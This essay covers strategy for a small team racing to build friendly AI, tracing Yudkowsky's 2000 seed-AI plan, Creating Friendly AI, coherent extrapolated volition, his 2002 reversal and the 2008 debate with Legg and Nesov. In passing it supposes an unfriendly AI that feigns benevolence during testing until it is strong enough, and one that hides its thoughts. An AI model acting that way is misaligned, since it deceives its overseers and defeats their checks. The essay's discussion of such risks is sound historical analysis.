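# How a small team should try to build friendly AI if unfriendly AI may come soon

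## The decision and the assumptions behind it

Friendly AI is a very capable artificial intelligence designed to benefit humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, brought the term into use around 2001. Since then, a few small groups have believed that someone may build a dangerous AI within years or decades, and that someone else must build a safe one first. A group that believes this may still not know what to do about it.

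A small team has four broad options. It can try to build the safe system itself. It can study how to build one without doing so. It can help or persuade the projects most likely to succeed, so that whoever finishes first has taken some care. Or it can try to delay everyone, which in practice means appealing to governments and the public. Ten people cannot do all four well, and the options conflict. If the team builds a system, it joins the race it is worried about, and publishing its research may speed up a careless rival.

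Much of the early debate concerns the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. He wanted to speed up the arrival of AI by building one, but soon began to worry that AI itself was the danger. The Institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, ran a yearly conference from 2006, and took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. It now campaigns to stop others from building AI. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it put public communication and policy change above its technical research.

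### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a friendly AI as one that benefits people and does not harm them, even once it can make its own real-world plans. This definition concerns only the AI's conduct, so it does not specify how the AI works inside or require anything like a human feeling of friendship. Yudkowsky rejected two shortcuts, limiting the AI's intelligence and feeding it false beliefs, because both stop working as the system gets smarter. An unfriendly AI is an equally capable AI whose goals nobody made safe, whether or not its makers meant harm.

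*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes a seed AI as one that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gains to do so again. If that process keeps accelerating, the result is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965.

Whether the process runs away depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky contrasted an average, *k*, of 0.9994 with one of 1.0006, a difference of roughly a tenth of one per cent. One improvement sets off a chain of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements. With *k* at 0.9994, the chain dies out after a total of 1/(1 − *k*), or about 1,667, improvements and leaves a useful program. With *k* at 1.0006, the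 total grows without limit and the result is an explosion.

Nobody has measured *k* for an AI, and it need not stay constant. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) conceded that the easiest improvements come first, so each later one may be harder. They still expected a fast rise, because they thought there might be a glut of hardware to run the software on by the time it worked, and that human intelligence was unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later treated the question as one of returns on investment and remarked that hardly anyone had tried to handle Good's thesis formally.

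### Five premises

The case for hurrying to build a friendly AI rests on five claims:

- AGI is possible.
- Its goals will not be good unless someone makes them good.
- The first such system may settle the outcome for everybody.
- Other people are already working on it.
- The team is small and poor beside them.

A claim of this kind depends on several uncertain steps, whose probabilities have to be multiplied. In the discussion under Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), an Institute strategy post, one contributor recalled how researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had estimated the danger. They gave separate odds that AI would arrive this century, that it would then improve explosively, and that the explosion would end in disaster. He remembered each figure as between 20 and 80 per cent, and the product as 10 to 20 per cent. Three even chances multiply to 12.5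 per cent, so a person can find every step plausible and still think the disaster unlikely. Even so, a 12.5 per cent chance of extinction would justify a good deal of effort.

In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi rejected the possibility of AGI, calling true AI "utterly implausible" and comparing the fear of it to a fear of monsters in a dark room. If he is right, all four options are pointless and the team should find another problem. Researchers had certainly been too hopeful before. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, predicted that ten men could make a significant advance on problems such as language and self-improvement in two months. In response to this kind of skepticism, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Institute argued only that a run of failed predictions does not show that a thing will never happen, in a 2010 paper.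 Someone who thinks AGI is possible but very remote has reason to fund research and the training of researchers, but no reason to start building.

An AI pursuing almost any large aim could harm people without malice, because it could find other uses for the energy and materials they need to live. Good behaviour in testing is weak evidence of safety, since an AI with bad goals might imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop. Some philosophers disagree and hold that any truly rational agent would be benevolent. On their view, the best plan is to build AI as fast as possible, and time spent on safety is wasted. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 came close to this. He feared nanotechnology and wanted a self-improving AI in place quickly so that it could decide what to do next.

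Of the five claims, the one about the first system matters most for choosing among the options. Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic classed strategies by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs one project, a majoritarian strategy needs most developers, and a unanimous strategy needs all of them. He thought raising a hundred million dollars for one project would be hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a worldwide political change. He considered unanimity impossible. Facts about AI that nobody can choose determine which kind of strategy humanity needs.

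| What AIs turn out to be able to do | What safety then takes |
|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and one friendly AI with human institutions can hold off any number of unfriendly ones | One success, early or late |
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones | Care by most developers, with the help of shared methods and laws |
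| The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity if unfriendly, or block every hostile successor if friendly | One success, at the first attempt, before anyone else |
| A single unfriendly AI can destroy humanity whatever the friendly ones do, and no AI can stop people from building more | Care by every developer, for ever |

Yudkowsky thought the first system would most likely be decisive, and he argued that a team should prepare for this even if unsure, because an AI that stays friendly through a sudden leap in ability should also stay friendly through a slow climb. This argument is reasonable for the design of the AI but weaker as advice on how the team should behave. A team that expects a single winner has reason to hide its work and distrust its rivals. If AI instead improves gradually and in many places, that team will have withheld knowledge that a majority of careful developers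 would have needed. A team that doesn't expect a single winner should care less about coming first and more about helping others and getting sensible rules passed.

Without rivals, a team could continue its research until it was sure its AI would be friendly. How much rivals matter depends on how much extra work safety takes. Yudkowsky guessed in 2001 that friendliness would take at most a tenth as much programming effort as the rest of the AI. A careless project would then gain little by skipping it, and differences in talent and money would matter far more. He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that crude methods, such as breeding programs by artificial evolution, worked as well as careful design. In that world a careless project would win, and he thought humanity might survive ten leading competitors but not a hundred. Later writers modeled this tradeoff between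 speed and safety mathematically.

The standard objection to delay also concerns rivals. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that a campaign against AI would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, giving reckless developers the lead. In 2001, Yudkowsky argued that if governments outlawed AI research, a fringe group or a rogue state would probably have the most advanced project.

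The decision also depends on the size of the team. In the 2000 plan Yudkowsky expected one or two full-time developers at first and a couple of dozen people later. By 2010 he and his co-authors described the Institute as too small to do all the necessary research and hoped to start programmes that others would carry on. A rich government or a large company can build the most advanced systems and perhaps set terms for everyone behind it. A small team can hope to finish first only if insight counts for more than money. The Institute's writers thought it did, because they suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new ideas. Developments since then have counted against this view. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay on the prospects for AI safety, lists massive increases in investment at the leading laboratories among the signs of fast progress.

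People who accept all five claims must still choose between building and delaying, and the choice depends on which of these two very hard things looks less hopeless. Yudkowsky accepted the claims in 2008 and concluded that one project should get friendly AI right before anyone else built something worse; he thought that halting the technology would need the unanimity he had ruled out. MIRI still accepted them in 2024 but reached the opposite conclusion, because two other estimates had changed. In its January strategy update, MIRI (2024) judged it very unlikely that alignment research, the later name for most work on friendly AI, would succeed in time to prevent human extinction. It had also grown somewhat more hopeful about agreements between governments, and noted that the release of ChatGPT had made many more people willing to discuss the danger. By December, MIRI (2024) thought an extinction-level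 catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended work on the most advanced systems.

### What "imminent" has meant

In the 2000 plan, Yudkowsky aimed to finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He set this target by working backwards from when an AI would have to exist to arrive before nanotechnological weapons, and he said that 2010 was not the most likely date.

Around 2010, writers on the subject usually estimated timelines in decades. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had said in 1993 that he would be surprised if machines surpassed people before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010) kept to that range in *The Technological Singularity*. The Institute was vaguer, with little confidence that human-level AI would come within the next few decades, but it wanted to plan for the possibility.

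By 2026 many people were estimating the time to AGI in years. *Have we already lost?* cites METR, a group that measures how long a task an AI can complete. In March 2025 METR found that this length was growing exponentially, and over the following year the trend held or sped up. The essay concludes that nobody can rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. The claim is only that this can't be ruled out, and it covers only coding, so it is not a prediction of AGI in 2028.

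How long the team has determines which work can produce results in time. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues recommended efforts whose benefits would compound, such as fellowships, conferences and new research programmes. That is sound advice if the team has twenty years, but if it has only two, most of the compounding won't happen.

### Four choices

A team that decides to act has to settle its goal, its deadline, how open to be, and what test it must pass before going ahead.

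Goals have differed enormously in scale. In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that would serve as a kind of operating system for all the matter in human space and make it impossible to harm anyone without their consent. The contributor who reported the Oxford estimates had a much smaller goal. They doubted that friendly AI would be ready in time, and hoped to steer other people's projects towards an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, because people could experiment with it and learn. Another contributor replied that an oracle would be close to an unfriendly AI but still far from a friendly one.

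The deadline is the date after which success no longer helps. If a team sets it too early, it will cut corners unnecessarily and may frighten its rivals into doing the same. If the team sets it too late, it will finish a careful design after someone else's AI has already changed the world.

The Institute quickly reversed its position on openness. Yudkowsky first planned an open-source project because volunteers would multiply the efforts of a tiny staff. In a note added to the plan by April 2001, he wrote that the Institute now intended to use a private team, because he had come to think that a seed AI might take fewer resources. The 2012 strategy post still included the questions of which open problems were safe to discuss in public and how much a friendly AI team would have to spend on security.

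Whether a team goes ahead depends on the evidence it demands before switching its system on. Yudkowsky wanted designers to assume that the first version must contain no unrecoverable errors. The 2010 paper asked for a guarantee only about what an AI is trying to do, not what it will achieve. For example, an engineer who inspected the chess computer Deep Blue might confirm that it searches for winning positions, but not that it will beat Garry Kasparov.

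But a team in a race must also weigh the danger of waiting. Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that people will accept a much greater overall risk for a small chance of complete safety. Rather than take a definite 20 per cent risk, they may prefer a gamble with a 5 per cent chance of no risk and a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk, which amounts to an overall risk of 85.5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a team should launch a system with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone if waiting is more dangerous. The rule is to go ahead when the chance that the team's own AI turns out unfriendly (*f*) is smaller than the chance of catastrophe if the team waits (*w*). The team has to estimate both numbers itself, but *w* depends on rivals whose work it mostly cannot see, and *f* depends on mistakes in its own design that it has not yet found.

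## 2000–2004: Racing nanotechnology, then stopping to solve safety first

When Yudkowsky announced his plan on 1 January 2000, in a message headed *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, he feared molecular nanotechnology rather than other people's AI. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had popularized this proposed way of building machines atom by atom in the 1980s. Such machines might copy themselves, and Yudkowsky expected powerful organizations to turn them into weapons that could kill everyone. By "the Singularity" he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. He wanted at least one such mind to exist, with enough power to prevent a catastrophe, before anyone built the weapons.

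### How he set the deadline

Yudkowsky estimated when each important technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. Drexler had predicted nanotechnology for 2015, according to a 1995 article in *Wired*. Yudkowsky gave it a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012. After some reported breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. He estimated 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer.

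He chose what to work on based on these dates. At the ordinary pace, AI would come about ten years too late and uploading about thirty, and he thought money could speed up AI much more easily than uploading. An AI project that gained ten years would finish in 2010, at roughly the same time as nanotechnology. Finishing in 2005 would leave some margin.

He compared courses of action by how much each would shift the odds. In his example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity, while for another the chances are 20 and 45 per cent. Suppose the Singularity is worth 1, the war is worth −*L* and everything else is worth nothing. The first action is then worth 0.5 − 0.3*L* and the second 0.45 − 0.2*L*, so the second is better if *L* is above 0.5. Someone who thinks the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity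 is good should therefore accept a Singularity five percentage points less likely to make the war ten points less likely.

Yudkowsky said that he never did these sums and only tried to get the relative sizes right to within a factor of ten. If small changes in the assumptions changed the answer, he said, the method was wrong for the decision. His deadline arguably failed that test. It depended on a ten-year gap between two guesses, one of which had an eighteen-year range, and if nanotechnology had been due in 2025 there would have been no reason to hurry. He also admitted that he had trouble picturing how the war would start. He could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through, what it could do at each stage or how long the software would take to write. His main argument was that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that make war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons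 lack them.

### Getting other people to do the work

Yudkowsky thought a true mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget to build. He therefore planned to release the core of the AI, which he called Aicore, as open-source software that anyone could use and improve, like the Linux operating system. Volunteers would test and debug it. Companies would pay to add modules that taught it about subjects such as cash flow or stock control, because the results would be useful to them.

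He chose a mundane first product, an AI that helped programmers write and repair ordinary software. By his figures, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so a modest saving could attract a whole industry. Every improvement would also bring the AI closer to understanding source code, which it would need to do to rewrite its own. Before that, he wanted to release a new programming language, Flare, because it was easier to build and explain than an AI and would earn the Institute some credibility.

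He called his development times "wild guesses". Flare would be good enough for AI work in one to two years. An early Aicore would do something impressive in two to three years, and a version fit for businesses would follow a year later. He did not expect many users in the first four years, which left six years for everything else. In the last stage, a central team would build the seed AI and rent a supercomputer for a few days to run it.

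In *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) had imagined a more public launch, with the Institute borrowing the world's spare computing power on 8 January 2008. The AI would start rewriting itself at 9 a.m. New York time, and the Singularity would happen by 2 p.m., leaving "No time to panic". He gave up on running the AI across the internet mainly because it would attract protests and regulation.

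Yudkowsky thought the Institute needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. About $10 million would pay for full development teams. He expected the Institute to reach the Singularity without fail, and perhaps in time, only if it had $100 million to $1 billion. The couple of dozen people he planned to employ could probably get there only if they had no deadline. By his own estimates, a small team could not win this race alone and needed either an industry working for it or a fortune.

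He wanted this team to be what he called a solid operation. A plan that requires half of people's maximum effort leaves slack for surprises. One that requires 90 per cent is a shoestring operation, which burns people out, and one that requires 100 per cent won't work. He thought full-time contributors should get salaries for the same reason, since asking them for sacrifices uses up commitment that the team may need in an emergency. He made one exception, because he thought building a mind would take extraordinary brilliance. The plan did not rely on finding any more geniuses, so in practice he would have to supply that brilliance himself.

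Yudkowsky's nightmare was that the Institute would have a working seed AI, almost ready to run, and that its board would lose their nerve or demand rules like Asimov's laws of robotics. To prevent this, he wanted to publish the Institute's accounts as well as its code, and to give the staff contracts that let them leave together and start again elsewhere. These arrangements protected the engineers from people who might stop them, but did not guard against the engineers being wrong. Yudkowsky was satisfied that someone who intimately understood the AI was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal".

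### If nanotechnology came first

In that case, the first priority was the survival of the species, ahead of that of individuals. Yudkowsky wanted space stations that could support life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a lasting culture, and stay clear of the fighting. The Institute could not build one, but it could do part of the design in advance, or at least pay for a paper on what a station would require. He also thought that the mere prospect of nanotechnology might set off a nuclear war. Safely stored records of AI research might then help the survivors win the same race ten or fifty years later.

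The fallback he rated highest was a "brute-force" seed AI. Nanotechnology would probably produce enormously powerful computers early on, so the team would design a program too crude to work on ordinary machines and keep it ready. His analogy was Deep Blue, which he believed examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, making it about a billionth as smart, yet beat him by searching so much more. A wide enough search might raise a stupid program to human intelligence in the same way. Running such a program at the first opportunity would leave almost no time to find out what its goals were.

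### From an open project to a closed team

Yudkowsky abandoned the open-source plan in little more than a year. In the note announcing the private team, he also cut the plan's long series of technologies to three stages of a seed AI. He now thought the AI industry might be unnecessary, but he kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he now believed.

His stated reasons were practical and did not include keeping dangerous knowledge from rivals. In July 2001, a mailing list member suggested that once the overall design was mostly complete, a project could keep dividing the work until each part was ready to code. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, replied that coding a mind would demand constant creativity and deep understanding from everyone involved, and that the problem would grow as the team worked on it. He said a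 part-time volunteer might take on a piece that the team could cleanly separate, but only as a member of the closed project.

This made a small team look much more capable. If the main obstacle was understanding, a few people who grasped the whole design would help more than a thousand volunteers, and the Institute no longer had to create an industry first. The change also had drawbacks that he did not discuss in the note. Closed code gets fewer outside testers, and engineers who fell out with the board could no longer count on taking the work with them.

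### Safety that was not supposed to cost time

In 2000 Yudkowsky had paid little attention to what the AI would want. His book-length *Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, tried to fill that gap. It divided the task into three parts. "Content" means getting particular decisions right, "acquisition" means giving the AI the ability to learn what is right, and "structure" means making it want to learn. He thought only structure was unique to friendly AI. Programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, and an AI that wanted to be friendly could help correct them, while one that followed a fixed list of rules would keep repeating them.

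He provisionally decided that the AI should respect what each person wants. It should not cause anybody pain, death or change against their will, and it should try to do what people ask. If someone chose to go on living, nobody could interfere, and the same would probably hold for someone who chose to die.

He also borrowed the engineer's idea of a conservative assumption. A conservative forecast of a toll bridge's income might assume half the expected traffic, while a conservative design for the bridge might assume ten times the traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. He thought the designers of a friendly AI should likewise assume that it will go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in hours or weeks, that it could hide its thoughts, and that they have made basic philosophical mistakes. He warned that a team expecting to win narrowly would probably lose.

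Despite this caution, Yudkowsky wanted to move fast, and he had a new argument for it. He argued that as computers improve, building an AI takes less skill, because computing power can replace understanding, but making the AI friendly takes as much skill as ever. The longer the world waits, the more people will be able to build an AI without being able to make it safe, until any good hacker can do it or it happens by accident. He concluded that the best time to build a friendly AI was soon after computers first became powerful enough for AI.

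The argument is a good reason not to delay safety research, but a much weaker reason not to delay construction while that research continues, because a team can use the extra years to learn how to make an AI friendly. Waiting then helps if the team's understanding grows faster than the computing power available to others. Yudkowsky did not treat the two delays as separate choices in 2001, since he expected safety work to be a small part of the project.

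Nanotechnology remained a reason to hurry. A friendly AI could work on defences against nanotechnological weapons and refuse to develop the weapons, whereas safe nanotechnology would do little to make AI safe. He had no faith in regulation. A review board would help only if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, and he did not believe anyone could write an enforceable law that guaranteed a friendly AI. He preferred to accelerate the technology he favoured, partly because a few supporters can make some difference that way, while a ban achieves nothing until its supporters have political power.

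### Why he stopped

About a year and a half later, Yudkowsky changed his mind about going ahead. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realizing that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everybody. He had no code to run, but he refused to take comfort from that because he had fully intended to write it.

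He had accepted for some time that an AI needed to be friendly, but failure had still not seemed real to him. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that cars crash but doesn't wear a seat belt. Being overtaken by a rival is easier to imagine. AI researchers who are told to work on safety often reply that projects that ignore it will then beat them, and he had once said the same. He now saw that this reply only compares one project with another, and that he was "not being graded on a curve." Whether a design kills people depends on the design, and even the most careful team in the world may not be careful enough.

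His other reason was that he had been in no position to judge the risk. He had argued carefully for going ahead without full knowledge, but someone who doesn't understand how such a system behaves can't estimate how much harm that ignorance could do. He compared such arguments to clever arguments for stepping on ground that may contain a landmine, which sound much less clever after the explosion. While he was so ignorant, only refusing to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe could have saved him.

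The new rule conflicts with a simpler one, which is to launch whenever *f*, the risk from the team's own AI, is lower than *w*, the risk of waiting. If *f* is 20 per cent and *w* is 50 per cent, the simpler rule favours launching but the new rule forbids it. The best defence of the new rule is that a team that does not understand its own design cannot justify the 20 per cent estimate. In 1997, Yudkowsky would presumably have assigned a low *f* to designs he later considered lethal.

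But refusing to launch doesn't reduce *w*. If a careless rival is a year from finishing, a team with a fairly safe design may save nobody by holding it back. The AI researcher Shane Legg raised a related objection in the comments under the essay. The rule is good advice for a beginner, whose real *f* is probably close to 100 per cent whatever he believes. It is much harder to defend for a team that has good evidence that its *f* is moderate and knows a worse team is about to finish.

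Stopping was also bad for the Institute's standing. Funders and other researchers wanted to see code, or at least a company that would write some as soon as it had money. Yudkowsky wrote that the field had no recognized place for someone who intended to build an AGI, did not yet know how, and was trying to find out. He had considered other routes to greater intelligence. A reader of the essay quoted a December 2002 message in which Yudkowsky offered his ideas for enhancing human intelligence to anyone who would spend at least $100 million a year on it. He thought humanity was paying too little attention for this to happen, and computers kept getting faster, so he stayed with AI.

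The story is one man's memory of his own thoughts, written six years later, but his other writing supports it fairly well. In 2001 he wanted a friendly AI almost as soon as computers allowed one. By 2004 he was describing technical problems that he would have to solve before his intentions mattered. He still meant to build the AI before anyone else did, but he now planned to solve those problems first.

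### The goal he meant to give it

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided friendly AI into three problems. One was keeping an AI's goal stable while it rewrites itself, which he considered relatively straightforward in theory, and another was choosing something good for it to do. The hardest was specifying any goal at all without accidentally killing everyone. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He also now listed brute force, his preferred fallback in 2000, among the ways to wipe out the human species.

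His answer to the problem of choosing a goal was coherent extrapolated volition. "Volition" here means what a person would want if they understood the situation. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His volition is for box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing and which he hopes to outgrow. If Fred became the person he wants to be, he would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.

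The AI would try to work this out for the whole of humanity, roughly as follows:

1. It models the minds of living people, in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, had thought for longer, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had spent years growing up and arguing together.
3. It checks how far to trust each prediction. Yudkowsky named three sources of doubt: "spread", when the answer is unpredictable; "muddle", when a person's wishes contradict each other; and "distance", when the person as they are now would find the answer hard to understand.
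4. It looks for wishes that agree. Strong and clear wishes count for more than weak and confused ones, so 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh 60 per cent.
5. It acts on the agreement, and needs less of it to prevent something than to bring something about. Where people's wishes don't converge it leaves the choice open, and if the whole result is too chaotic it calls a programmer or shuts down.
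6. It asks what humanity would want to run next. The answer might be a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all.

Because of the last step, Yudkowsky called the procedure an "initial dynamic", a starting point that humanity could replace. On the SL4 mailing list, he explained that the same collective volition would also decide what the AI's code should be, so the AI would not be an independent agent trying to satisfy humanity's wishes from outside.

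Yudkowsky chose such an indirect approach because he did not trust programmers, himself included, to write down what is good. He argued that if human psychology contains 245 separate drives and a team copies only ten, the AI will disregard the other 235. Even a correct copy of present-day morality would preserve its errors. He pointed out how recently Black Americans had been made to sit at the back of the bus, and thought later generations would find comparable wrongs in his own time. An AI that extrapolated people's moral growth might discover such mistakes before it made them permanent.

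He also wanted to give people no reason to fight over the first AI. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers building it and asked what advice he would want them to follow. He could not tell them to adopt his values, because they would tell him to adopt theirs. Both sides might accept a procedure that counted everybody and that neither could steer. A group that expects a rival's AI to treat it fairly has less reason to rush out its own. But it would have to believe that the rival was sincere and had the skill to keep its promise, and both are hard to check when the rival's team is closed.

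The programmers would be allowed to stop the AI but not to choose what it does. They might appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve or reject it. After a rejection, they could try another reasonable definition of what humanity wants, up to about three in all. Choosing among three outcomes gives a team log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Trying sixteen would give it 4 bits, and the team would then be choosing the future it preferred.

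A judge of this kind might not be much protection. Yudkowsky was sure that even a good future would contain something to horrify people today, as much of life in 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800. The judge would have to tell horror at moral progress from horror at a real disaster. Yudkowsky also conceded that extrapolated humanity might be selfish. If 80 per cent of people were indifferent to cruelty, they might permit the torture of newly created minds or take the vote away from the other 20 per cent. He would not write a bill of rights into the procedure to rule this out, because he expected at least three out of ten rights he chose to be mistakes.

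LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a later summary by the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, lists two main problems, the great difficulty of building such a thing and the possibility that human values do not converge. Yudkowsky called his own essay obsolete two days after writing it. He had confused a procedure for choosing the future with a description of a pleasant future, and he now doubted whether the rules about weighing agreement belonged in the first version. The essay does not explain how to build any of it. The Institute had a goal for its AI but no design that could pursue it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues would later set that goal aside in favour of one limited task.

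### The missed dates

Nobody ran a seed AI in 2005, in January 2008 or in 2010. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky as an AI forecaster, because he had offered 2010 as a deadline, and in his announcement he made even that conditional on starting soon. He also dropped the open-source plan so early that nobody found out whether volunteers and companies could have built what he wanted.

Yudkowsky's forecast for nanotechnology failed. He had given it a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 if no greater intelligence came first. None did, and by the end of 2020 nobody had built Drexler's self-copying machines. One failed forecast can be bad luck, but the whole case for hurrying depended on this one.

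He later judged that the Institute would have killed everyone if it had kept to its schedule using designs like those of 1997. It would have done so while trying to escape a weapon that did not exist. The Institute never came close because it lacked the programmers and the knowledge, and in those years that lack protected people more reliably than its precautions did.

The missed dates are weak evidence about whether AGI is near now. They came from one man's guesses about when various technologies would mature, whereas the shorter estimates of the 2020s draw on measurements of what AI systems can already do. The missed dates also can't settle whether solving safety first was the better strategy. By 2004 Yudkowsky was calling the deadline unknown, so the new plan had no target date.

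## 2008: Could a cautious small team finish first?

Yudkowsky now meant to solve the problem of friendliness before he built anything. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, thought a team working in this order would lose the race, because he expected friendliness to take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build. In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he also argued that anyone who studied friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss something important.

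### Legg's alternative

Legg pointed out that the Institute was one small group among many doing AI research. It had chosen a harder version of the problem and allowed itself fewer methods. He concluded that it was unlikely to come first, and that its work was therefore unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky judged the field's strongest techniques unsuitable for friendly AI. Users of neural networks could not tell how the networks reached a decision. Evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, produces code that does what its makers asked in the cases they tested but may also do other things. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could rewrite itself repeatedly while keeping exactly the same goal. He feared that researchers would perfect powerful public techniques that were good only for building unfriendly AI,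 so that a friendly project would have to redo thirty years of work.

The most capable AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks. This supports Legg's doubt that a team could come first without the usual methods. It also supports Yudkowsky's fear, since people who use neural networks still struggle to see what happens inside them.

Legg's own advice was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", whoever built it. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought that worrying about AGI safety was nuts, even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. It might not be hard to build a safer machine than people who had never considered safety. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, Legg preferred one that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would, since a provably safe design would be useless if it came too late to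 prevent that.

Yudkowsky replied with the argument of his essay, that building friendly AI is like taking an exam with a fixed pass mark, where a student who runs out of time still fails. He also denied that a team could add safety to a finished AGI. In his view, friendly AI research was AGI research with most of the possible designs ruled out as unstable, so a team that had built an AGI by other means could reuse little of its work to make a friendly one.

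He added that a researcher can in theory watch both the problem and the competition, but in practice people who watch the competition never see how hard the problem is. He said he had been one of them.

Even if all this is true, it doesn't answer Legg's objection. A hurried design may be worthless because the pass mark is fixed, but that gives a slow team no extra time. When Legg wrote that the Institute was unlikely to get there first, someone finished his thought with "then we're all doomed." If that was true, the Institute had even more reason to look for a plan that didn't require it to get there first.

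### Can an AI be slightly safer?

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, defended Yudkowsky with a different argument. He wrote that arriving sooner is worth nothing unless the team knows its plan leads to a better outcome than its rivals' plans. But if a team knew its design had even a 1 per cent chance of working, he would count that as a design for friendly AI and launch it to escape a disaster that was otherwise 99.9 per cent likely.

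This is the same rule as launching when *f*, the risk from the team's own AI, is below *w*, the risk of waiting. Here *f* is 99 per cent and *w* is 99.9 per cent. Legg could have accepted the rule too, but the two men disagreed about whether a hurried team could ever honestly claim a 1 per cent chance of success.

Nesov thought it almost never could, and compared the task to finding a 150-bit secret key. Suppose a team has worked out 100 bits and must guess the other 50. Its chance of success is 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a thousand trillion. Finding ten more bits at the last minute would raise that to 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, which is a thousand times better but still leaves the team almost certain to fail. He expected that a team that understood enough to justify a 1 per cent chance could use the same understanding to reach something like 99 per cent.

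Legg asked for a concrete case in which someone would not want to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible. Nesov answered that he did not dispute the aim, but that small improvements would not achieve it. If the leading project agreed to stop and let a safety team redesign its system, it would have left the race and become a friendly AI project. Legg could fairly have replied that this would be a success for his plan, since persuading the leading project to change course may be easier than taking the lead.

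Yudkowsky set himself a very high standard, though he told a commenter that he did not expect absolute certainty. He wanted an exact statement of what friendliness meant in the design, and a mathematical proof, probably computer-assisted, that the AI had this property when it started, assuming the chips worked properly. He also wanted a theory of what the AI would check before each change to itself. He thought a lower standard would not force anyone to think about the real problem.

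Other commenters doubted that the future was pass or fail. One suggested that outcomes for people now alive might range continuously from good to bad. He mentioned a 2008 survey that apparently put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2100 at 5 per cent, and warned that treating the future as pass or fail could itself do harm if outcomes were really a matter of degree. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI, thought a breakthrough was more likely to come from practical work than from theory alone. If it did, people who had spent years on the theory would be well placed to advise on the next steps. If the winning team listened to that advice, the Institute's research would have some value even if the Institute didn't finish first.

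Nesov's analogy with a key assumes what he needed to show. A key is useless until complete because its designer made it that way. Whether an AI's goals work the same way depends on how badly the AI behaves when its makers get them nearly right, and in 2008 nobody had a capable AI to test this on.

### How much safety research is enough?

A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Yvain argued that an AI written that day by someone who had thought about friendliness was already more likely to be friendly than one written by a competitor who hadn't. The careful team should therefore keep researching only while it was still confident of finishing first. Yvain asked for the minimum amount of research after which going full speed ahead would give a better expected result than more research.

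Yudkowsky didn't give an amount, but he said his competitors didn't intimidate him, and he used his younger self to explain why. In 2000, he said, he was about as able as someone can be and still charge ahead regardless. By 2002 he was about as able as someone can be and still accept loose standards, and he gave those up within months. He argued that anyone much abler would see the danger and stop, and anyone less able would waste years on methods that didn't work. He said the outcome hung on one last thread, the hope that no sufficiently capable person would stay careless for long.

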